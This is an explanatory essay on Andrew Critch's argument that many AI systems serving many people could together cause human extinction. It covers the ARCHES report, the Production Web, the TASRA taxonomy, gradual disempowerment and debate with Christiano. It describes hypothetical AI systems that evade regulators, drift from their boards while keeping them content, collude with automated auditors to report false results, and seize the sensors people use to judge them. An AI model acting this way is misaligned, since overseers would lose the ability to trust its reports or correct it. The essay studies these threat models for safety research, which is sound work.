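# Andrew Critch's argument for research on many people and many AI systems

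## The 2020 report: one or many people, one or many AI systems

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI could drive humanity extinct even if every AI system does what its user wants. Many systems working for many people could together produce a disaster that none of those people asked for. Critch therefore wants researchers to study situations involving many people and many AI systems before powerful AI systems are widespread. Critics reply that getting each system to do what its user wants would remove most of the danger.

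Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), first set out the argument at length in a report with David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI researchers who already had some interest in extinction risk and wanted to know what technical work might be relevant to it. In 2020 that work mostly meant AI alignment, the effort to get an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. Researchers usually pictured one system and one user. Critch and Krueger compared their research agenda with five earlier ones, four of which did not directly address AI systems that serve several people. The exception, a 2015 agenda by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touched on the subject in a section on law and ethics.

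Critch and Krueger's goal is existential safety, by which they mean preventing AI from causing human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term "existential risk" also covers futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Critch and Krueger left those futures out because people disagree about which ones count, whereas almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Critch later widened "existential safety" to include preventing comparably bad outcomes.

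### Delegation instead of alignment

Critch and Krueger use "delegation" to mean people handing a task, or responsibility for it, to one or more AI systems. They classify it by whether it involves one or many people and one or many AI systems, with the people listed first. In single/single delegation, someone might ask an AI assistant to book a flight. In single/multi delegation, a company might run a fleet of warehouse robots. In multi/single delegation, the residents of an apartment block might share one AI system that controls the heating. In multi/multi delegation, passengers might travel the same road in self-driving cars from rival manufacturers.

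The warehouse company counts as "single" because Critch and Krueger define a stakeholder as either a person or an institution united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. They admit that it is an open research question when a real institution meets that standard. Counting AI systems is also awkward, since a thousand cooperating programs might be one system or a thousand. Critch and Krueger treat a unit as separate if a lot of information moves around inside it and comparatively little passes between it and other units.

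The 2020 report introduces new terms, although "alignment" was already in use, because the meaning of "alignment" becomes unclear when there is more than one person or AI system. It is fairly clear what it would mean to align one system with one person, but much less clear when several people want different things. With several systems, alignment could mean aligning each system with its own user or aligning the whole collection with somebody, and one can happen without the other.

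Critch made this point in a 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. One listener quoted long passages from it in a blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020). Critch imagines a world full of people and AI systems, where some people are quickly getting rich and others poor, and asks whether the AI is aligned. He answers, "It's aligned for some of them." He thinks the debate over whether such AI is aligned matters, but that one can ask whether AI caused human extinction without settling it first.

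The same listener recounts Critch's comparison with pollution. Nobody wants everyone else to pollute the atmosphere, yet people drive to work, because the driver gets the whole benefit and suffers only a tiny part of the harm. Economists call such harm to others an externality. In the interview, Critch named externalities among many AI systems and their stakeholders as the most likely route to extinction. This claim is stronger than any in the report, where he and Krueger say only that such a route exists and is worth preparing for.

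### Prepotent AI

An AI system has to be very powerful before any of this threatens the species. Critch and Krueger call the relevant level of power prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if, first, deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and second, no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Nudging the change in a different direction does not count as stopping it.

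Critch and Krueger avoid starting from "superintelligence", Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, because an AI system could become unstoppable without being that intelligent. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Machines that replicated and used up resources quickly enough could overwhelm civilization in the same way. Critch and Krueger also describe AI that outperforms the world's scientists and engineers at research, and AI that manipulates nations into giving up their resources. They also wanted a new term because Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to rely on the AI behaving roughly like a rational agent with goals, and they wanted an argument that would hold even for AI that does not.

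That freedom matters for the multi/multi case, because a whole economy can be prepotent when no single machine in it is. Critch and Krueger sketch one in which automated corporations take over finance, manufacturing and mining until they can trade and grow without people. Humans would then have nothing to bargain with. (Critch later expanded this sketch into a story he calls the Production Web.)

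Critch and Krueger use what they call the human fragility argument to get from "unstoppable" to "deadly". People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most ways of transforming the Earth would eliminate at least one of the conditions people need, so a prepotent AI system would probably kill everyone if nobody had taken care to make it safe. The weak point is the assumption that nobody takes care. An AI system picked at random from all possible systems might well be lethal, but companies do not pick at random, and they build for customers who need these conditions to live. Critch and Krueger recognize this, saying that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they decline to estimate how much would be enough. CHAI (2020), in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish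 “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”*, was less guarded and described the threat from prepotence as "arguably inevitable".

### From one system to many

Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful AI system that reliably serves one stakeholder. Critch and Krueger expect this tidy arrangement to fall apart along four paths:

- Outsiders notice how much the system can do and press for a share of control.
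- The creators fall out over how to use it. They may never have discussed the matter, perhaps because they doubted the project would succeed, and now the stakes are enormous.
- The owners find that they can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
- Rival research groups see what is possible and build their own.

Struggles over control add stakeholders and copying adds systems, so single/single delegation turns into multi/multi delegation. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. Strictly, they claim only that soon after single/single delegation to a powerful system works, people will likely have reasons to compete for control of it and to copy it. This is hard to dispute, but a government might still keep its system secret or forbid copies. Whether a world of many systems and many owners would be dangerous is a separate question.

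Critch and Krueger give both sides of that question. An optimist can say that people will coordinate through treaties, laws and standards bodies when they need to, without special technical research in advance. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol banning their production. Similarly, the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy, produced the protocols the internet runs on.

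A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms working for competing investors interacted and the US stock market plunged. Critch and Krueger also cite the First World War, in which generals had not adapted to the machine gun and mustard gas. They then ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than people do now. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also grow before anyone had worked out how to restrain them.

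The examples differ mostly in speed. The ozone treaty came fourteen years after the discovery, which is quick for diplomacy but far too slow for a crash that happens in a day. If AI systems interact as fast as trading algorithms, the ozone precedent is little comfort. The war is a weaker example for Critch and Krueger's purpose. Its weapons came out of a century of development, so they were hardly a sudden shock. The war is good evidence that people fail to coordinate, but it gives little reason to think computer scientists could have helped, since it isn't obvious what technical research in 1910 would have prevented the slaughter.

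Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two views. They remark that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. They also make a value judgement, which they call multi/multi preparedness, that it is wise to think in technical detail about what multi/multi delegation might do to society, and about possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. This judgement is easy to accept, since even a modest chance that the pessimists are right would justify some preparation. It does not settle the much harder question of how many researchers should leave alignment to do this work.

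### How useful research can do harm

Critch and Krueger partly agree with the view that alignment has to come first and the rest can follow. They call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society, and they doubt that anyone could manage many systems without being able to manage one. Research progress on single/single delegation therefore helps with everything else.

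The 2020 report describes a risk that arises at deployment. In its scenario, a breakthrough in single/single delegation comes while multi/multi delegation is still poorly understood. Companies release several AI systems at once, each built to serve a different stakeholder, and the systems begin to interact. The engineers designed each one for its own user and didn't properly account for how the systems and their users would affect one another. This leads to mistakes, some of them dangerous if the systems are powerful enough as a group. Society usually learns from such mistakes after they happen, but it couldn't learn from one that killed everybody.

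So the same piece of work can have benefits as research and harms through deployment, and Critch and Krueger want people to assess the two separately. In the interview passages in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch argues that a company cannot sell a powerful AI system that nobody can get to do what they want, so once alignment works, the technology enters the economy and the time for preparing has run out. Alignment researchers had long warned that AI might become powerful before they knew how to align it. Critch warns them that their own work might likewise succeed before people are prepared for the results.

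This counts against doing alignment research first only if alignment is what is holding back deployment and research on multi/multi delegation can make real progress before the products exist. The first condition is plausible for systems that fail in ways customers notice. It is much less plausible for a system that seems to work well and fails later, because a company could sell it without solving alignment.

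### The 29 research directions

Most of the report is a catalogue of 29 research directions, which Critch and Krueger sort by the four kinds of delegation.

| Kind of delegation | Directions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 12 | Making an AI system's decisions explainable; learning a person's preferences; safe shutdown |
| Single/multi | 8 | Mathematical models of coordination; making messages between AI systems readable to people |
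| Multi/single | 5 | Helping overseers settle disagreements; sharing control of one system |
| Multi/multi | 4 | Criteria for outside oversight of developers; social contract learning |

For each kind, the report asks whether people can understand an AI system, instruct it, and regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Some research directions are in tension. For example, one would keep an oversight committee's discussions private from the AI system it oversees, and the next would have the system model how such a committee deliberates.

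Critch and Krueger's example of research for many people and many AI systems is social contract learning, which aims to make AI systems respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions live together. They illustrate such terms with Alice and Bob, employees of different companies who go on a date. Alice offers to have her company buy widgets from Bob's company at an absurdly high price. Bob may not know the law, and the deal would benefit his company's shareholders, but he turns it down because Alice is betraying her employer. An AI system trained only to serve Bob's company might accept the deal.

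Critch and Krueger suggest starting with self-driving cars. When two of them meet, at least four parties are involved, counting the passengers. Each car must respect the other vehicle while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer. Even if each car handles its own encounters sensibly, the cars together might still jam a city's roads, so manufacturers also have to consider the whole traffic system. Critch and Krueger hope that solutions for cars will teach general lessons about introducing autonomous machines into society, but they worry that someone will apply a solution in a field where it does not work.

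The last direction on the list is more mathematical and starts from program equilibrium, a concept in game theory. Two players each submit a computer program to play a game for them, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own program after seeing the other's. Let *H* be a human, *Q* an AI system, and *P* a program that predicts very well how *H* would play against *Q*. If *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium, Critch and Krueger call the triple (*H*, *P*, *Q*) a human-compatible equilibrium. This gives some assurance that the relationship between the human and the AI system is stable, depending on how accurately *P* predicts *H*. Their example of an unstable relationship is a business owner who outsources the layout of her blog to a search-ranking firm, then the headlines, then the writing, until she has no role left in it. They want to find economic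 roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace the person.

Only four of the 29 directions concern the multi/multi case, which the multiplicity thesis makes urgent, while twelve concern the case researchers were already studying. This is partly because there was little multi/multi work to build on in 2020. Critch and Krueger say explicitly that they are not arguing for any order of priority among the directions, and they discuss possible harmful side effects of each one. Critch published a ranking of research areas on his own that November.

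### First reactions

The blogger who transcribed the interview welcomed the new terms and admitted to having assumed, without examining the idea, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. In the same post, the blogger asked a good question about prepotence: could there be a superintelligence that people could stop, and would it still threaten their existence?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the report in issue 103 of the Alignment Newsletter and returned to it in issue 118, after the podcast. Shah found the case for risks beyond alignment "reasonably compelling" and was inclined to rate them about as important as failures of alignment. Shah gave those failures a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people worried about the long-term future did nothing extra. Shah disagreed with Critch's view that extinction was far more likely to come from the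 interaction of many systems and many people. Shah argued that governments, regulators and security agencies already try to prevent such harms, especially any that could plausibly kill everyone. Shah also doubted that technical research would be the remedy, since humanity seems to have handled comparable problems mainly through governance and regulation. In the comments, Shah conceded that nearly all of this optimism depends on there being no jump as sudden as the one in the report's thought experiment.

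Another objection in those comments was to Critch's expectation that companies would solve single/single delegation more or less by default, because they need it to sell products, leaving the multi/multi problems neglected. The commenter did not expect economic incentives to solve single/single delegation well enough or soon enough. They wrote as an author of the report and disagreed with Critch by name, so they were presumably Krueger.

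## How harm could arise with no single AI system or company at fault

The 2020 report only sketched how an automated economy might stop needing people. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, filled in the details and added other stories in which AI wipes out humanity and no person, company or AI system is the main cause. (A "multipolar" future has several powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors, none of them dominant.) Critch thinks technical researchers worried about extinction pay too little attention to the processes that connect people, companies and AI systems.

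### A group walking to a restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. An agent here can be a person, a company, a government or an AI system. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because the others keep going if something distracts one person, and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who leads, and the leader may change several times on the way.

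A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, and vice versa. Tourists following a guide can get past many kinds of interruption, but not the loss of the guide, so their walk is robust but not agent-agnostic. Four people carrying a piano can swap corners, but they all have to stop if one lets go, so their process is agent-agnostic but not robust. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained agent-agnosticism in terms of roles. Writing as tkgilbert, he suggested checking whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before considering what any particular firm might do.

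Critch notes that when friends are walking to a restaurant together, it may be easier to keep one of them away by changing the whole group's plan than by talking that friend out of going. He suspects some dangerous processes involving AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the rules everyone operates under.

The comparison has a limit. The straggler catches up because he wants dinner, while the companies in Critch's main story keep automating because any company that stops will lose business to one that doesn't. They might all prefer to slow down, but a conversation, which is enough to call off dinner, wouldn't end their race. They would need an agreement and some way of enforcing it.

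### The Production Web

The story begins with several technology companies selling software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work, including some that takes soft skills, such as settling conflicts. Firms that use it heavily outcompete firms that don't, so it spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

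The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they start trading with one another. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, and factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a "production web" that supplies everything its members need. One company develops a version of the software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

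At first people do well, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Lawsuits under competition law fail because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies no longer need to keep people happy. They gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not, until nobody can survive.

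Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments see no way to carry one out short of civil war. In a much faster version, programs that make business deals on their own begin covering the Earth with factories around the start of the second year.

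They also share competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does for temperature. A company that insists on human managers loses customers, and a country that insists on strict rules loses industry. Departures from automation therefore tend to shrink, although nobody has planned this. If the loop is strong enough, we can predict that automated systems will replace people even if we don't know which jobs will go first.

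The variants illustrate this idea, but they can't be evidence for it, since Critch wrote all of them to end in extinction. The one with the banks is the most useful because people in it see part of the problem and respond. Their response fails because countries undercut one another. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether real governments would do the same, and on how quickly those who hold back would lose out to competitors. A reviewer who assigns Critch's post to every researcher they mentor objected that it assumes a significant part of the economy will always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. The reviewer thought more work on the stories could address most of this objection. But if competitive pressure is weak or slow, people have much longer to notice the problem and agree on a response.

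### Changing the agents or changing the pressures

One can explain the disaster as the combined result of many agents' actions, or as the result of competition that first took control away from people and then drove them extinct. Critch considers these descriptions compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, but they suggest different remedies.

If the agents explain the harm, the natural remedy is to make sure each of them has strong preferences against sidelining or killing people. Some critics think this would be enough, because they see the companies in the story as simply misaligned. If competition explains the harm, the remedy is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch calls both kinds of remedy valuable and "arguably necessary". He admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable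 in any given industry, or what would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

Gilbert believes that particular market failures are the most likely route to disaster, and these might require new legal grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply regulation, which might keep up with the technology better than ordinary lawmaking. He regards this as an attempt to start a RAAP that would protect people. A RAAP is just a process that is hard to derail, which is an advantage when the process is good.

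Flash War, Critch's other main story, is about two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons. Each announces that it will answer any attack by annihilating the enemy. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other it alerts human officers with public orders to retaliate. One day a system malfunctions and everybody dies. Putting humans in the loop makes no difference because they follow the same policy of deterrence. The deterrence fits the definition of a RAAP well, but the war itself fits less well because it needs a malfunction, and more reliable sensors would make it less likely. Critch grants this and says the war can also be called an accident. A similar repair would not stop the Production Web, because every machine in it may be working as its makers intended.

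Critch credits several earlier versions of these ideas, including risk 2b in his report with Krueger (unemployment from automation leading gradually to extinction), the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans, and Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's "structural risk", which comes from relationships between agents. He wanted to add an explanation of why such processes persist and why it matters so little who carries them out.

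### TASRA's decision tree

Two years later, Critch and his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell included the Production Web in a broader classification of AI risks, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* borrows a method from safety engineers, who start from a failure they want to avoid and ask yes-or-no questions until every possible case fits into a category. In *TASRA*, the failure is society-wide harm that AI contributed to, and the questions are about accountability.

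| Question | Where the answer leads | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI technology? | No: Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | The Production Web |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No: Type 2, bigger than expected | A test set of machine-written hate speech leaks |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No: Type 3, worse than expected | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another |
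| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | No: Type 4, willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that harms its users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | No: Type 5, criminal weaponization | Criminals load delivery drones with explosives |
| | Yes: Type 6, state weaponization | Drones kill large numbers of people in a war |

A case moves to the next question only if the answer is yes. Types 2 to 6 all depend on what the creators expected or wanted, so they apply only when there is an identifiable group of creators. Type 1 covers everything else. Critch and Russell give a smaller example of Type 1, in which a free algorithm predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, and some of those who can't find work turn to theft. The police use it too, and arrest more unemployed people. Those arrests lead the algorithm to predict a higher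 chance of arrest for these people, which makes it even harder for them to find work. The employers and the police each have an understandable reason for using the algorithm, but together they trap a group of people in poverty.

Could something similar happen to everybody? Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or regulate. They also mention ants that live on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. The Production Web is their story of how humanity might come to depend on an AI industry in this way. They analyse it in four steps:

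1. AI spread while it was helping its users.
2. People gradually gave up control, because competition rewarded companies for automating internally and for dealing with other automated companies.
3. Humanity couldn't agree on when to slow down or stop, or by how much.
4. Once the automated companies could supply one another, neither production nor consumption gave them a reason to protect people, and they eventually became harmful.

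In the second step, a separate economy can form because fast companies prefer automated trading partners to slower ones they would have to wait for. Without that preference, automation would only produce many efficient firms that still sold to people. The fourth step is weaker, because companies that lose a reason to protect people don't necessarily gain a reason to hurt them. Harm follows only if the companies compete with people for something scarce, or damage it as a side effect, and if no law or built-in constraint prevents this.

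Critch and Russell name three problems to solve:

- **Regulation.** Governments will eventually need to regulate algorithms and their interaction with people as they now regulate food and drugs.
- **Oversight.** One or more institutions must watch what they call the "algorithmic economy" worldwide, and check whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it.
- **Technical analysis.** A new discipline is needed to classify algorithms by the social and technical setting in which they operate.

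The food and drug model doesn't fit Type 1 very well, because such a regulator mostly examines one product at a time, and each product in the Production Web might pass. Critch and Russell recognize that auditing individual companies will not be enough, so they also propose worldwide oversight. As a first step, they suggest requiring companies to report their use of computing and communications, as they already report their use of money.

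### How useful the taxonomy is

Announcing the paper on the Alignment Forum, Critch (2023) hoped it would persuade more people to look for risks with logically exhaustive arguments. The tree is exhaustive because every answer leads to another question or to a type of risk. But Critch and Russell warn that being exhaustive doesn't make a taxonomy useful. For example, sorting all disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but uninformative. Their taxonomy is useful if its types call for different remedies, and Type 1 calls for its own because there is no single creator to instruct or punish.

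The classification then depends heavily on what counts as a unified group, the same difficulty Critch and Krueger left open in 2020 when they defined a stakeholder. If one vendor supplied the management software to every company in the Production Web, the story might become Type 2 or Type 3 with hardly any change in the events. Flash War is also hard to classify. No single group created both countries' systems, which suggests Type 1, but each system is a state's weapon, which suggests Type 6. The tree's first question therefore can't reliably separate harm that comes from interaction from harm that comes from one creator's mistake, so the tree works better as a reminder to consider both.

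Other researchers have used the classification without emphasizing this distinction. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, included it among 74 frameworks from which they collected 1,725 AI risks. They based their taxonomy of causes on a different framework, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Critch and Russell had called that framework non-exhaustive because it assumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Slattery and colleagues changed it considerably, and their version has a category for risks whose cause is unclear or lies in the interaction between people and AI. They also found that Critch's subject was still rare, with only 7% of the frameworks covering risks from several AI systems interacting.

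### What changed between the two versions of the story

In the 2021 version of the story, each company's aim was, loosely, "maximizing production" in its industry. In the 2023 version, the aim was a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. This change makes the story easier to believe, because real companies try to grow and beat their rivals, while producing for the sake of producing sounds like a design error. It also moves part of the blame to the people whose decisions the software copied.

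The ending also changed. In the 2021 version, humanity runs out of what it needs to live, while in the 2023 version it has to decide when and how to physically stop the companies. At best, a coordinated shutdown leads to decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, there is war with the automated companies, or people die before they can organize a defence. This is more plausible than people watching passively until the end, but it is hard to reconcile with an earlier line in the same story, where people are already "unable to stop them from operating". If a shutdown can succeed, the production web was not prepotent in the sense of the 2020 report, because people could still stop it. The danger would then be that they agree to do so too late, or that stopping it would cause so much hardship that they keep putting it off.

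### Gradual disempowerment

The stories do little to explain why companies and governments serve people reasonably well today. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Krueger, argue that people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions can't run without human work. If AI does the work, the unintentional influence disappears and the deliberate influence gets weaker. They say this risk matches the one in Critch and Russell's analysis of the Production Web.

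Labour has received around 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. When AI takes over the work, people stop earning that money, and whoever or whatever has it instead does the spending.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems can create and pass on would no longer have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and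 people did much of the spreading, but this cultural pattern survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

States depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and citizens can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. This comparison is probably their best evidence, because it draws on states that already exist. It doesn't show that states funded this way inevitably become less responsive. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while a state needed its citizens may survive after it stops needing them.

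The paper mainly adds to Critch's account by describing how these three areas affect one another. If the state supported people whom the economy no longer needs, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. This would move the problem from the economy to politics. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have more power over what they believe. In the Production Web, regulators are too slow or too afraid of losing business. Kulveit and colleagues add the possibility that regulators act, and that their success makes people more dependent on them.

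Kulveit and colleagues also describe outcomes short of extinction. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get food, land or energy even as the economy booms. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, which brings back the wider definition that Critch and Krueger had set aside in 2020. Critch himself still expected the process to end in extinction. In a 2024 passage that they quote, he gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over the Earth to AI and die out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, though the stories don't support so precise a figure.

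They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for a remedy. They propose measuring people's loss of influence, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, better democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns their economic scenario into a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. It places most of the available safeguards after AI is already in use.

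The sociological objection is that this account assumes people will hardly resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers, for example, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

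Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted policing to make revolt increasingly difficult. Jedlička's historical examples are not very reassuring either, since the machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Differences between countries matter more. If a cautious country can keep its people in work and still prosper, Critch's control loop is weaker than he supposes. If it falls behind and has to give in, as in his variant with the banks, resistance in one place will only delay the outcome. None of these authors has measured how far caution would set a country back.

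## The objection that aligning each AI system would remove most of the risk

Several researchers think the Production Web could end in disaster only if its AI systems were badly aligned, so ordinary alignment research would be the remedy. They debated this with Critch in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The main critics were Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI. Christiano agreed with Critch that better coordination would help people handle almost any threat to their survival, but the two disagreed about what goes wrong in the story.

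### Would aligned companies stop serving their shareholders?

Christiano points out that a company loyal to its shareholders would also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition would push it to invest heavily, but an aligned company would still use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Christiano therefore asks which decision would turn such a company against its shareholders.

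Critch answers with a story about boards of directors. At first an automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without meeting. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop, partly because antitrust law discourages such agreements between rivals. Each company gradually serves people less well, with its board's approval at every step.

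For Critch, then, alignment is a matter of degree, and a small shortfall can add up. He notes that 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, whereas 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is nowhere near 1. The second figure is about 4 in 10^44, the chance of getting a million decisions right in a row when each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. It is humanity's chance of survival only if the failures are independent and any one of them is fatal. If most failures are minor, the same error rate would produce about 100 bad decisions in a million, which a company could survive and often correct.

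Christiano accepts that alignment comes in degrees, but he thinks Critch's AI chief executive has very little of it. The system keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, which he calls a "paradigm example of being misaligned". He would expect this if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies used existing methods anyway.

In this exchange Christiano has the better argument. Less supervision explains why a company makes more mistakes, but not why the mistakes all lead towards a world without oxygen. A loyal human manager whose board stopped meeting would make some bad decisions, but wouldn't let the board starve. Critch does suggest that the mistakes share a direction because companies find it easy to agree on simple aims, such as producing more, and hard to agree on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. His case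 then depends more on how companies bargain with each other than on reduced supervision.

Another commenter gave Critch better support by distinguishing a company's share price from its shareholders' interests. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a rival that the shareholder has also invested in. The company's AI might follow instructions perfectly and still leave the shareholder worse off. An AI system that served all of its shareholders' interests would avoid some of this harm, but a factory's owners bear only a small part of the harm from its pollution. This is the externality problem from Critch's comparison with pollution, and aligning each company with its owners would leave much of it unsolved.

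Christiano also found the story, in which shareholders lose everything, hard to reconcile with Critch's earlier claim that companies will solve alignment because they need it to sell products. Critch replied that companies will release AI once it is reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, and that this may be much less reliable than humanity needs. With this reply, Critch makes his two claims consistent, but he also concedes that the AI in the story is not very well aligned.

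### Christiano's own story of failure

Critch's and Christiano's views were closer than their argument suggests. Critch published his post on 31 March 2021, and a week later Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which also describes a gradual loss of control as AI spreads through the economy. The first failures are small. In one case, an automated factory colludes with the automated auditors that assess it, and they report an excellent quarter that brought in no revenue. People respond to each failure with a patch or better monitoring, and this works for a while. Eventually the AI systems forcibly seize the sensors and feedback mechanisms that people use to judge them, and humanity dies out.

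In both stories, AI brings real benefits, people see warning signs, and competition discourages them from stopping. Christiano puts more weight on how hard it is to get AI to pursue what people want when it can make things look good instead. He also said that in his story alignment is somewhat harder, and society handles AI more competently, than he expected. In Critch's story, companies face stronger competition and people make fewer fixes.

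Rohin Shah, who reviewed both stories for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that each requires a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that greatly reducing either one would make the disaster implausible. Critch agreed. This is a considerable concession, because good enough alignment would then prevent the Production Web by itself. His remaining argument is that competition may stop companies from ever making alignment good enough.

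### How quickly ruthless competitors would win

Critch worries that companies and cultures that care only about gaining resources will outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. Suppose the average actor saves and invests 99% of its income, and a more humane one saves 95% and spends the rest on people. Christiano estimated that the humane actor's share of the economy would fall by about half in the time the economy took to grow 10,000-fold.

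The loss is actually smaller than that if everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to saving. When the economy grows by a factor *G*, the humane actor's wealth grows by *G*^(0.95/0.99), so its share is multiplied by *G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1). For *G* = 10,000 this is about 0.69, a loss of just under a third. Its share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. Lower saving rates give very different results:

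| Saving rate, against an average of 99% | Remaining fraction of original share | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 0.43 | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 0.11 | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 0.01 | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.001 | 10-fold |

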